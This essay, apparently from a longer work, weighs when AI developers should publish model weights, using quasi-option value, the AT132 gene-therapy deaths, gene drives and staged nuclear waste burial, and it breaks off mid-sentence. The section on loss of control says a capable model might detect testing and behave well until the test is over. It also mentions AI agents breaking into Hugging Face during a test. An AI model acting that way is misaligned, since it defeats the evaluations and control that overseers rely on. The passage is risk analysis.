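Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or next year. Publishing now brings benefits worth 10 this year, counting everyone affected. Next year the published model will bring further benefits of 20 if it turns out to be harmless, which has a probability of 0.8, or a loss of 60 if it doesn't. The expected value of publishing now is

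10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 14.

That is positive, so a simple calculation favours publishing. But suppose researchers will find out by next year whether the model is harmful, even if nobody publishes it. The developer can then wait, and publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 20 = 16.

Waiting is better, although it gives up a year of benefits. If the developer had to decide next year without new information, waiting would be worth only 16 − 12 = 4. The other 12 comes from being able to learn before choosing, and economists call it the quasi-option value.

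A permanent step can still be worth taking. If this year's benefits were worth 13 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 17, and the developer should go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility alone is no reason to refuse, but has to be included when weighing costs and benefits.

People seem to understand that they should commit themselves less now if they expect more information later. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that they will do so. The prediction has exceptions, especially when people can choose how much to commit, not just whether to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prediction holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for people who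 are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A developer that shelves a model for a year without studying anything loses a year of benefits and learns nothing from the delay.

Sometimes people can learn only by taking the irreversible step, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for taking at least part of it. An oil company can't be sure whether there is oil under the seabed until it drills. But Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common than they look. People can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without felling the forest. Even if some development is necessary, the amount matters, because if one exploratory well is enough to find out,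 the company doesn't need to build the whole oilfield.

Without publishing a model's weights, a developer can still learn much of what publishing them would reveal. It can remove the refusals from its own copy, retrain it on dangerous material, give it good tools and ask experts to try their hardest to misuse it. It can also first offer the model to the public as a service that keeps the weights private. But it can't reproduce everything that thousands of strangers might try over several years, so some of the learning depends on release. I expect that part to be smaller than advocates of early release suggest, but nobody has measured it.

 

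Closed testing has drawbacks too. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) works out when a company considering an AI system should start with a limited pilot. The pilot is better than waiting only if the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost and the lessons carry over to the full system. Tewari works for a venture capital firm and his model is about business returns, but the same test applies to a closed release before an open one. A developer whose filters block every dangerous request during the closed release may learn very little about what the model would do without them.

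### When waiting closes options

Waiting can also close off choices, which the example so far has left out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate change. A government deciding when to cut emissions has to weigh spending money it can't recover against letting the planet warm while it waits, which may do some permanent damage.

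AI developers face a similar problem when they delay a release. A treatment that a model helps to discover may come too late for some patients. Defenders may need open models that already exist, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July break-in. A competitor may also publish an equally capable model while the developer waits, in which case the delay protects nobody.

The competitor can go into the earlier calculation. Let H be the loss if the model turns out to be harmful, and let q be the chance that a competitor publishes an equivalent model before anyone knows. Assume that the competitor's model brings the same benefits and harms next year, but arrives too late to bring any benefit this year. Publishing now is worth 26 − 0.2H and waiting is worth 16 − 0.2Hq, so waiting is better if

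q < 1 − 50/H.

Waiting is better if the chance of being overtaken is below 1 in 6 for a loss of 60, or below 95 per cent for a loss of 1,000. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway is therefore fairly good for moderate harms but poor for catastrophic ones, unless the competitor is almost certain to publish.

Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a leading developer that spends six weeks on tests runs a fairly small risk of being overtaken, while one that waits two years will almost certainly be overtaken. Short delays with a definite research plan therefore seem worthwhile, but a long delay needs some agreement among competitors.

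Diekert's model gives reasons for both pessimism and hope about such an agreement. Under his formula, ten users go to about 51 per cent of the maximum, compared with 35 per cent for a single user, and their risk of disaster rises by the same amount. But if the present level is valuable enough, each user does best to stay there as long as the others do, so the shared danger can hold them back without any enforcement. If each expects the others to take everything, though, each does best to take everything too. Unlike AI companies, the users in his model also agree about the danger.

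The value of waiting can also matter less than more basic uncertainties. The OECD cites work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but that uncertainty about what the forest was worth mattered considerably more. A developer may likewise gain more from estimating the harm better than from refining a theory of when to wait.

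### Which conditions hold for AI

Whether small steps help against misuse depends on the danger. Computer hacking meets several of the conditions that make them useful. A model that is slightly better at finding software flaws will probably cause somewhat more damage than the last one, so the harm grows with the size of the overshoot. Failed and minor attacks give defenders some warning, and defenders can repair software between releases. Small steps give them a better chance of keeping up, even though nobody can withdraw the models.

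Biological weapons come closer to Diekert's assumptions. If a published model gave a competent group the last piece of help it needed, the first public sign might be the attack. The size of the overshoot would still matter somewhat, because an even better model could help less competent groups. But even a small overshoot could be catastrophic, so taking a small step offers little reassurance. The best hope is research that doesn't require releasing the model, such as expert tests on a secure copy.

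Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. This danger is unusual because crossing the threshold can remove the way back. A developer that holds every copy of a model can normally switch it off, but past the threshold it no longer can, so a small overshoot might be as bad as a large one.

Warning signs may appear below the threshold. Staff noticed some before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they let the test continue. A more capable model might also detect when people are testing it and behave well until the test is over. If so, the signs would become less reliable as the danger increased, and a series of safe steps would be poor evidence that the next one would be safe.

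Small steps work best against gradual social harms, such as people losing skills they no longer practise or relying on chatbots for company. These harms probably increase with use and have no sharp threshold. Researchers can compare schools, firms or countries that adopt AI at different rates, which is much closer to a bandit problem than to a reservoir. But the effects may take years to show, and by then habit may make people unwilling to give the technology up. That may be a bigger obstacle to going back than the permanence of the model file. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users objected and got it back within days.

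### From testing to prediction

In ordinary staged escalation, the people in charge can justify a step by showing that they would notice a mistake and correct it. Before a permanent step, they need good evidence that it isn't a mistake, so they have to put the work into predicting the result that they would otherwise have put into observing it.

Reactor operators already make predictions before they approach criticality, but a wrong one usually only delays them. A developer that wrongly predicts a model is safe to publish will discover the error too late to correct it.

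The prediction also has to cover how the model will behave after people modify it. They will remove its refusals, retrain it and connect it to tools that don't exist yet. A developer that tests only the original version, with its safeguards in place, won't have predicted how the versions many users run will behave.

Developers can test how accurate their predictions are on recoverable steps first. Before each closed release, a developer could write down a range for how well the model will do on hacking tests, or how often users will get around its safeguards, and then compare the range with what happens. If it was 90 per cent confident in each of ten ranges and only six contained the true result, it should be much less confident about an open release. Even a good record would be weaker evidence that the developer can predict dangers unlike any it had predicted before.

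Some faults are very hard to predict. OpenAI did not recognise how serious the flattery in its GPT-4o update was until after general release. If it had published the update's weights on the first day, it would have learned the same thing but could not have withdrawn them. So before any permanent step, a developer should generally take the widest step it can still reverse and allow enough time to study the results.

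The evidence a developer needs before an open release should depend on how much harm is plausible and how far the model goes beyond what is already available. A strict requirement to predict a model's effects could block every open release, since nobody can prove that a new model is harmless. If similar models have been open for a year, their record is a reasonable guide to what one more will do, and withholding the new one would achieve little. A developer about to publish a model well ahead of every open one has no such record, so everyone else would have to rely on its forecast.

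## How gene therapy, gene drives and nuclear waste burial handle steps that cannot be undone

Doctors, geneticists and nuclear engineers also have to justify some steps by predicting their effects. A gene therapy can remain in a patient's cells for life after a single infusion. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, could keep spreading after its makers wanted to stop it. Engineers can dig up buried nuclear waste for a time, but each stage of burial makes this harder. People in all three fields still work in stages, and they take extra precautions because they may not be able to undo a step.

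### Gene therapy: one infusion per patient

Gene therapists often use a virus that can no longer reproduce to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. They can't retrieve the virus after the infusion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Considerations for the Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (2015), warns that some cell and gene therapies have permanent effects even after the product has gone. Some therapies insert their gene into the patient's DNA, where it can switch on neighbouring genes and cause tumours. Several patients who received this kind of gene therapy for a severe immune deficiency later developed leukaemia.

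In non-binding guidance, the FDA considers the risks of most gene therapy trials unacceptable for healthy volunteers. It also warns that the starting dose is hard to set. Researchers normally scale a drug's dose from animals to people by body size, but this is less reliable for gene therapies, partly because species respond differently to the product. Experience with a related product may be a better guide.

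Gene therapy developers have often raised the dose about threefold at a time, whereas the classic scheme for cancer drugs starts by doubling it. The FDA asks developers to adjust the increments to the evidence on their own product. Smaller increments have drawbacks, even for a treatment that cannot be undone. Most patients in a first trial receive only one dose, and antibodies against the virus that carries the gene can make a second dose useless or harmful, so a patient who gets too little may lose the chance of a better dose. When the disease is rare, there are also few patients to spread over many dose levels.

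Most of the extra caution in gene therapy trials concerns timing. As in other first-in-human trials, staff stagger treatment and follow stopping rules. The FDA wants the interval between patients to be long enough for early harms to appear, judging by animal studies and earlier patients, and to take account of how long the product stays active. These measures protect only the patients who have not yet had the infusion.

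To catch late harms, the FDA recommends following gene therapy patients for 15 years if the virus inserts its gene into their DNA or can lie dormant. It doesn't usually expect developers to finish this follow-up before starting another trial or applying to sell the product. Waiting 15 years after each of four dose levels would take 60 years. Developers therefore take the next step knowing little about the harms that take longest to appear, even though the field expects such harms.

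### The deaths in the AT132 trial

AT132 is a gene therapy for X-linked myotubular myopathy, an inherited muscle disease that mostly affects boys. About half of those with the severe form die before they are 18 months old, and the survivors usually depend on a ventilator. Shieh, Kuntz and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and efficacy of gene replacement therapy for X-linked myotubular myopathy (ASPIRO)*, report on a trial that gave 24 boys a single infusion. Seven received 1.3 × 10¹⁴ vector genomes per kilogram of body weight, and 17 received 3.5 × 10¹⁴. (A vector genome is one copy of the genetic material that the virus delivers.)

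Three boys died after receiving the higher dose. The FDA halted the trial on 7 May 2020, after the first death. On 23 December it allowed treatment to resume at the lower dose only, with closer liver monitoring. The one boy treated after the restart died about two months after his infusion, and the FDA halted the trial again on 3 September 2021. All four boys had liver failure when they died.

Animal results before the trial had looked reassuring. In *Re: “Moving Forward After Two Deaths in a Gene Therapy Trial of Myotubular Myopathy”*, a letter written after the first two deaths, Shieh, Bönnemann and colleagues (2020) say that healthy monkeys had tolerated 8 × 10¹⁴ vector genomes per kilogram, more than twice the trial's higher dose. Mice and dogs with the disease had shown no such liver damage either. According to the letter, the three boys who had become seriously ill by then were older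 and heavier than most, so they had received some of the largest total doses. All three also had signs of earlier problems with bile flow from the liver. None of the six boys given the lower dose had fallen ill in this way.

The fourth boy was two and a half and weighed 14.7 kilograms. His total dose was less than half the smallest dose given to the three boys in the letter, but he too had earlier signs of poor bile flow. When the trial began, doctors hardly recognised this problem as part of the disease, and the entry rules screened mainly for a different liver condition. The harm seems to have depended on the state of each boy's liver as well as on the dose, so a dose that was safe for most boys could be far too high for another. Six safe results were also weak evidence, because if a dose kills one patient in seven, there is a 40 per cent chance that the first six all survive it.

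In the four boys who died, blood tests showed liver trouble between one and four weeks after the infusion. The first two deaths came months later. At Northwick Park, there was no warning of TGN1412's danger before it caused harm. The AT132 doctors had more time, but they could not remove the therapy, and drugs to suppress the immune system did not appear to help.

The treatment also helped many of the boys a great deal. Sixteen of the 24 came off their ventilators, including all six survivors at the lower dose, although one of those later needed part-time support. None of the 14 untreated boys came off theirs, and three died. The investigators caution against comparing the two groups directly, because they followed them for different lengths of time and weaned them from ventilators differently. Coming off the ventilator typically took well over a year. A team that wanted to see the full benefit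 of the lower dose before trying the higher one would have had to wait at least that long, while untreated boys remained at risk. Still, given how well the lower dose worked, I think a longer wait would have been justified.

SCGE's database of gene therapy trials lists *A Study of AT132 in Young Children With X-Linked Myotubular Myopathy (XLMTM)* as inactive. The trial's sponsor, Astellas, has since moved to a therapy that uses a different virus. According to the database, the planned doses in *Study of ASP2957 in Male Participants With X-linked Myotubular Myopathy* are 1 and 2 × 10¹² vector genomes per kilogram, around a hundredth of those in the AT132 trial. Doses of different viruses aren't directly comparable, but if the new virus reaches muscle more efficiently, patients may get the same benefit from a much lower dose.

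### Building in a way to withdraw

Before treating anyone, researchers can build a means of withdrawal into some therapies. Antonio Di Stasi and colleagues reported an example in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2011. They gave donor immune cells to five children and teenagers who had received stem-cell transplants for leukaemia. The cells were meant to help fight infection, but the researchers knew that such cells sometimes attack the patient's own tissues.

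They had therefore added a gene called iCasp9 to the cells, which makes an altered form of a protein that starts a cell's self-destruction. The altered protein does little until doctors give a drug that joins its molecules in pairs and activates them. Four of the five patients developed the attack on their tissues. In those four, a single dose of the drug killed more than 90 per cent of the modified cells within 30 minutes and ended the attack, which did not return.

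This made a dangerous step recoverable because the attack developed slowly enough for doctors to notice it, and the drug worked much faster than the attack could cause lasting damage. The drug didn't need to kill every cell, because the few that survived did not bring the illness back.

A switch that kills treated cells suits cells that a patient can live without. The gene therapy AT132 delivers its gene to muscle, including the heart, so killing the cells that received it could kill the patient. Doctors also can't add a switch to cells they have already infused, so they have to include it before they know whether they will need it.

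### Gene drives: a field trial that may not stay small

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. Many gene drives raise that share by copying themselves. The drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut using the drive as a template. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes one to nearly all its offspring.

If copying always works, carriers suffer no disadvantage and the animals mate at random in a large population, the drive's share of the gene copies after n generations, pₙ, follows

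1 − pₙ = (1 − p₀)^(2ⁿ),

where p₀ is its share at the start. From one in 1,000, it rises to about 64 per cent after ten generations and 98 per cent after twelve. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around one in 1,000.

Under these assumptions, cutting the release to a thousandth of its size delays the spread by only about ten generations, which for many tropical mosquitoes is roughly a year or less. A small release of a drive may therefore eventually reach the whole population, whereas a small drug trial exposes few people however long it runs. Real drives are less reliable, because a very small release can die out by chance, and mutations can stop the enzyme from recognising its target.

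The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends testing them in phases. Researchers begin in the laboratory and indoor cages, move to small trials in outdoor enclosures or isolated places, then make larger releases in stages and keep monitoring afterwards. In a 2018 cage study, Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive targeting female fertility had spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations and wiped out the populations.

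Staged testing works less well once researchers release a self-sustaining drive outdoors. They need a field trial to learn how the drive spreads among wild mosquitoes, but that trial may itself start a permanent spread. An island site may contain it, unless the wind or a boat carries a few mosquitoes to the mainland. Even a first release planned as a small trial could therefore leave no later chance to stop the drive. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing organisms with gene drives into the environment, though they favoured laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

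Researchers can practise releases with modified insects that carry no gene drive. In 2019, the research group Target Malaria released several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. It released a second strain, also without a drive, in August 2025. Later that month the government halted the project, closed its mosquito facilities and ordered the samples destroyed. The country could still end the experiment because the mosquitoes already outdoors could not spread their modification indefinitely.

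Other researchers redesign the drive so that it runs out:

- A split drive keeps the cutting enzyme in a separate part of the genome, where animals inherit it in the ordinary way. The drive can copy itself only in animals that also inherit the enzyme, and it loses its advantage as the enzyme becomes rare.
- A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears if carrying it is a disadvantage, and the parts that depend on it then lose their help one after another.
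- A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population. A few escaped animals should not establish it elsewhere, and people could in principle remove it by releasing enough wild ones.

These designs make a small trial much more likely to stay small, but they require releasing more animals, often repeatedly, which could make them impractical for fighting malaria across a continent. A successful trial of a drive that fades also doesn't show what a self-sustaining one would do over many years.

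Some researchers have also proposed a second drive that would overwrite the first. This might stop some of the damage, but the second drive would have to catch up with the first and would leave its own genetic material in the population, so it would not fully undo the release.

### Burying nuclear waste by stages

Countries that plan to bury their most radioactive waste want the rock and the engineered barriers around it to keep people safe without anyone having to watch over it. The project involves decades of decisions, from choosing a site to closing the last tunnel. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) defines reversibility as the ability to go back on these decisions, and retrievability as the ability to recover the waste. The agency recommends agreeing in advance on hold points and the criteria for turning back.

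It describes how retrieval becomes harder on what it calls the R-scale, which follows a package of waste through six stages:

1. in storage, before disposal
2. in an open disposal cell underground
3. in a sealed cell
4. in a zone whose access tunnels are also sealed
5. in a closed repository
6. in the distant future, as the package slowly degrades.

With each stage, retrieval costs more and safety depends less on people looking after the site. Even at the last stage, the agency considers recovery possible in principle, given enough money, technology and determination. The engineers therefore lose the ability to reverse course more gradually than a developer that publishes a model. They can stay at the third stage for another decade without losing the options they have there.

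Keeping the waste within reach can make it less safe, though. Until workers fill and seal the tunnels, people have to maintain the site and guard material that includes plutonium. If a war or a financial crisis interrupts that work, an open repository could be more dangerous than a closed one. Retrieval would also expose workers to radiation and require somewhere safe to put the waste. But sealing too soon makes it much harder to fix a faulty container. Engineers can reduce this trade-off by using longer-lasting containers or tunnel filling that is easier to dig out, provided these don't weaken the barriers around the waste.

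The agency says a closed repository must be safe even if nobody ever retrieves the waste. It warns against using retrievability as an excuse to go ahead with a project that nobody has shown to be safe. None of the national programmes it studied relies on retrieval to make a closed repository safe.

Bergen counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop it and undo its bad effects. He cites the scholar Yannick Barthe's objection that predictions about a nuclear waste repository become less certain the further ahead they reach, so people become more likely to need to retrieve the waste as retrieval gets harder. Plans typically keep the waste accessible for up to about a century, but it remains dangerous for many thousands of years.

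This objection is right about the distant future, and being able to retrieve waste mainly helps with mistakes discovered in the first decades. But keeping a repository open for thousands of years would require a government or company to look after it throughout, and a promise to do that is even less convincing than the geologists' promise. Leaving the waste in surface stores has the same problem. Refusing to bury waste that already exists doesn't remove the danger, so a permanent step can be the more cautious choice.

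### What AI developers can adopt

The rule for closed repositories applies directly to AI. A developer should publish a model's weights only if it would accept the consequences of never getting a copy back. It can still plan to ask websites to remove the files, but it shouldn't use that plan to justify the release. The rule also covers a private model that thieves could probably steal. If the model's safety depends on nobody else having the weights, the developer needs either better security or a model whose theft would worry it less.

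The monkeys given AT132 received a larger dose than any boy, but they didn't have the liver trouble that apparently made the therapy dangerous. A developer could likewise test an AI model very hard in its own laboratory and miss a weakness outside it, such as hospital software that nobody has updated for years. Developers need to assess the people and systems a model could harm as well as test the model itself.

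AI developers can also start with a small exposure, but only while they keep the model's weights to themselves. They can give a hundred testers access, wait, and then admit a thousand, much as a gene therapy trial staggers its patients. Sending the weights to a hundred testers is more like a small gene-drive release, because one leak can make the model available to everyone, which is roughly what happened with LLaMA.

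Developers can also wait longer between open releases. They could base the wait on how long serious misuse took to appear after earlier releases, as gene therapists use the timing of harm in earlier patients. Waiting would protect people from the next model in the meantime, but anyone could still download the current one. As with AT132's slow benefits, or the late leukaemias after the gene therapy for immune deficiency, some effects will take longer to appear than any developer is likely to wait.

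Built-in withdrawal is the hardest of these measures to apply to AI models. A developer could add a switch that disables a model on a signal, but anyone with the weights and the software that runs them could try to remove it. The switch in the young patients' immune cells worked without anyone trying to keep the cells alive. The split drive suggests a more promising approach, in which the developer publishes part of a model and keeps another essential part on its own servers, so that switching off those servers disables every copy. But users would then depend on the developer again, and someone might train a replacement for the missing part. Chips that run a model only with a current licence could have a similar effect, if nearly all suitable chips had the feature and nobody found a way around it.

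Gene therapy is a poor comparison for AI models mainly because a therapy doesn't copy itself to other patients. When the FDA's second order stopped the AT132 trial, 24 boys had been treated, and nobody else could receive the therapy from them. The agency takes even slight spread seriously and asks developers to check whether patients shed virus that might reach other people. Nuclear waste doesn't multiply either. It stays in a known place and becomes less radioactive, while a model's weights can be in thousands of unknown places and work just as well in ten years.

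Of the three, a gene drive is most like a published AI model, because both can keep spreading after new releases stop. A gene drive spreads more slowly, since each round of copying takes a new generation of animals, and it mostly stays within one species or its close relatives. People can send a model around the world in an afternoon and adapt it to new uses, but it spreads only if people or software copy it, and its copies need chips to run.

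The cases also differ in whether the people at risk can consent. The parents of the boys in the AT132 trial could weigh the risk against a disease that was likely to kill their sons. People who live near a gene-drive release may get a say through their government, but those across the border may not. Almost nobody affected by an open model has agreed to its release, and many will get little benefit from it. This lack of consent and benefit is a reason to demand stronger evidence than for a gene therapy trial, even where the risk to each person is much smaller.

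## How large a permanent step should be

A developer that publishes a model can't correct a bad choice afterwards, so it has to limit the size of the step in advance, and four rules can help. A step should be no larger than the warning zone, and no larger than the developer's proven surplus of safety allows. The developer should wait between steps as long as harm might take to appear, and it should take reversible steps before permanent ones.

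The examples below measure capability in simple units. AI has no such scale, so the numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

### Steps no larger than the warning zone

Some thresholds have a warning zone just below them, where people can already see signs of danger such as failed attacks or near misses. Suppose this zone is 1 unit wide, and people at level 2 see no signs. The threshold can't lie between 2 and 3, because they would then already be in the zone. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 10, and they want to reach level 6.

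If they go in one step, they cross the threshold whenever it lies between 3 and 6, which has a probability of 3/7.

If they take steps of 2, they stop at level 4 and check for signs of the threshold. They have already crossed it if it lies between 3 and 4. If it lies between 4 and 5, they see signs and go no further. If they see no signs, the threshold must lie above 5, so the second step crosses it only if it lies between 5 and 6. Their total risk is 1/7 + 1/7, or 2/7.

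With steps of 1 they never cross it. Whenever they see no signs, the threshold is more than 1 unit away.

| Plan | Cross the threshold | Stop at a warning | Reach 6 safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 4 | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Two steps of 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| Four steps of 1 | 0 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The chance of reaching 6 safely is the same in each case. The smaller steps only replace disasters with early stops.

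More generally, let w be the width of the zone and L(x) the probability that the threshold lies above x. Someone at level s who sees no signs, and takes a step of size a larger than w, crosses the threshold with probability

[L(s + w) − L(s + a)] ÷ L(s + w).

If a is no larger than w, the risk is zero. If w is zero, there is no warning, and splitting the increase into steps doesn't reduce the risk, as Diekert found.

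The rule assumes that people know how wide the zone is, that the signs appear before the next step, and that people notice them. If they overlook the signs one time in five, steps of one unit carry a total risk of about 9 per cent. Steps of half a unit give them two chances to notice, which cuts the risk to under 2 per cent if the chances are independent. If they use the same flawed test both times, the second chance may not help. They also have to act on what they see. OpenAI's staff noticed worrying behaviour before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test continue.

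The zone is probably fairly wide for hacking but may be close to zero for biological weapons, at least in public. If a developer can't find a reliable sign in closed tests either, this rule gives it no basis for publishing anything more dangerous than what is already available.

### Steps no larger than the safety surplus allows

Engineers follow a similar rule when tuning machines by trial and error. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that search for the best setting by trying one after another, while avoiding any whose measured value falls below a safe minimum. Researchers have used these algorithms to tune robot controllers and electrical stimulation of the brain.

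The algorithm starts from settings that the engineers know to be safe. It also needs a limit on how fast safety can change between settings. If f(x) is the safety of setting x and d is the distance between two settings, the assumption is that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Here L is a number called the Lipschitz constant, the fastest plausible loss of safety per unit. In the version of the algorithm set out in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), a new setting counts as safe only if the estimated safety of a known setting, minus L times the distance, is still at or above the minimum. Using a cautious estimate, the largest permissible step is therefore

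(estimated safety − minimum safety) ÷ L.

Suppose a developer scores a model's safety at 80, the minimum is 50, and the score can fall by at most 10 for each unit of capability. The surplus is 30, so the next step can be up to 3 units. If the developer takes all 3 and the score falls by only 5 per unit, it drops to 65. The next step can then be up to 1.5 units, and if the score keeps falling at that rate, the one after can be up to 0.75. The steps shrink as the score nears the minimum, much like the dose increases in a cancer trial.

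The result depends heavily on L. If the score really falls by 20 per unit, the first step takes it from 80 to 20. If the developer sets L at 100 to be safe, the first step can be only 0.3 units. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that people typically don't know this constant, and that a worst-case value is usually so large that it prevents progress.

Even in engineering, practice has been less strict than theory. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, all implementations of the standard algorithm and its variants used rules of thumb that void the safety guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes their proposed algorithm, LoSBO, as needing only a known Lipschitz bound for its safety. But according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimating the Lipschitz constant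 is about as difficult as estimating the quantity it replaces. An engineer can sometimes work out from physics how fast a machine will respond, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how fast danger grows with capability.

### When an ability appears suddenly

If a dangerous ability appears all at once, no useful value of L exists. Suppose a model's safety score falls from 80 to 30 within a hundredth of a unit. L would have to be at least 5,000, and a surplus of 30 would then allow a step of at most 0.006 units. A developer that had chosen L from the smooth stretch before the drop would take too large a step and cross the drop.

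Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found jumps of this kind in small language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the right token highest. The probability the model gave that token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

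The timing of the jumps in performance varied randomly between runs. Larger models learned a task earlier on average, and some small ones never learned it. Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on. Copying the new patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. A model may therefore be very close to gaining an ability without ordinary tests detecting it.

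Other researchers think that many sudden jumps come from how people score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument that accuracy on a whole task can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) also derives sudden jumps from smooth changes at the level of single tokens. Suppose a task needs 50 correct choices in a row. If the chance of getting each one right rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent.

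This would help a developer foresee a jump, because the developer could track the individual choices. The jump could still be harmful, since an attacker may gain far more from a plan that works than from one that fails at the last stage. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of a single token, a measure that should change smoothly, and it jumped anyway. However, their models were tiny and the tasks very simple. A complicated skill such as hacking may draw on many small abilities that appear at different times, in which case it could grow fairly evenly.

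*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 warning that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as developers scale up their models. Testing after training removes some of this danger, because the developer can measure an ability that has already appeared, if it thinks to look for it. The developer should test the exact checkpoint it plans to publish, since another training run of the same size may produce different abilities. The Lipschitz rule is then needed mainly because people outside the laboratory will use the model in ways the developer didn't test.

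### Waiting for delayed harm

A quiet period after a step may mean that the step was safe, or that the harm hasn't appeared yet. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks some time before it breaks. In their model, a catastrophe is triggered when some quantity, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, passes an unknown threshold, but nobody observes the catastrophe until later. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't yet been observed.

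Their model assumes an exponential delay, which means that a harm already on its way is equally likely to appear in any month, however long it has been pending. If a step had a probability p of triggering harm, and the average delay is m months, the legacy after t quiet months is

p e^(−t/m) ÷ [1 − p + p e^(−t/m)].

Assume that a step has a 10 per cent chance of having triggered harm, and that such harm takes 6 months on average to appear. If none has appeared after 6 months, the chance that it is still to come is 3.9 per cent. That chance falls to 1.5 per cent after 12 months without harm and to 1 per cent after a little over 14.

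A developer that moves sooner adds a new risk to what is left of the old one. Suppose it keeps taking steps at regular intervals, each with a 10 per cent chance of triggering harm if no earlier step has done so. If nothing happens for a long time, the legacy just before each new step settles at these levels:

| Interval between steps | Legacy just before the next step |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 per cent |
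| 6 months | 6.5 per cent |
| 3 months | 17 per cent |
| 2 months | 28 per cent |

AI developers have been releasing models at the shorter intervals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in February, April and June 2026. It kept the weights of all three private, but Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and those of its successor by September. Nobody knows the chance that any of these releases triggered serious harm, and it may be far below 10 per cent. At 1 per cent per step, three-month intervals would leave a legacy of only 1.6 per cent. But three months is a short time to discover most kinds of serious misuse.

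Assuming an exponential delay may also be too optimistic. If attackers need at least six months to prepare, the legacy stays at 10 per cent through the first six quiet months. A developer can also misjudge the average delay. If it is really two years, 14 quiet months leave a legacy of about 5.8 per cent.

The best response to a high legacy depends on whether people can still reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié give the example of a pandemic that may be about to overwhelm hospitals. If a government puts a high value on saving lives, a high legacy calls for a strict early lockdown, which it can relax as the legacy falls over time. But if people can do little to limit the damage, a higher legacy makes it optimal to take more risk and enjoy the benefits while they last, a response Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

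A developer that has published a dangerous model can't take it back, but this doesn't put it in the fatalist's position. Others can still prepare for the harm by repairing software or stockpiling medicines, and an even more capable model could make it worse. In Liski and Salanié's model, by contrast, people can lower the level again, which is impossible after a permanent step. Fatalism also has little force unless the legacy is high. When Liski and Salanié work out where people should stop in the fatalist case, they weight the danger of triggering a new catastrophe by the chance that none is on its way. With a legacy of 3.9 per cent, that weight is still 96 per cent.

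Time without a catastrophe should reassure people only if most of the risk-taking happened long ago. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models an unknown tipping point. Crossing it raises the rate at which a catastrophe may arrive, but nobody sees the crossing. Suppose two countries have emitted the same total amount of pollution, one mostly long ago and the other mostly recently, and neither has suffered a catastrophe. The first has good reason to think it hasn't crossed the tipping point, while the second has learned almost nothing from surviving so far.

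Guillouet and Martimort also find that good news of this kind makes further caution more worthwhile, because restraint achieves little if people have probably passed the tipping point already, but can keep them from passing it if it still lies ahead. In one of their numerical examples, the decision maker starts out 90 per cent sure that the point has been passed, and acts almost as if there were nothing left to lose. After about five periods without a catastrophe, that probability has fallen to around 6 per cent, and the decision maker has become more cautious than someone who knew from the start that the point lay ahead. A developer that has published several models without apparent harm might instead conclude that it can be less cautious.

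### Recoverable steps first

In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of four versions of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each version was about two to three times the size of the one before, and the ratio fell each time. In May, OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions so that researchers could work on detecting machine-written text before the largest model was available.

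Each of these releases was a permanent step. GPT-2 was so weak by present standards that we can learn little from its record about the danger of publishing a model today. But OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research, and at each point it could still withhold the next version.

A developer can now learn much more before it publishes anything, by widening access in this order:

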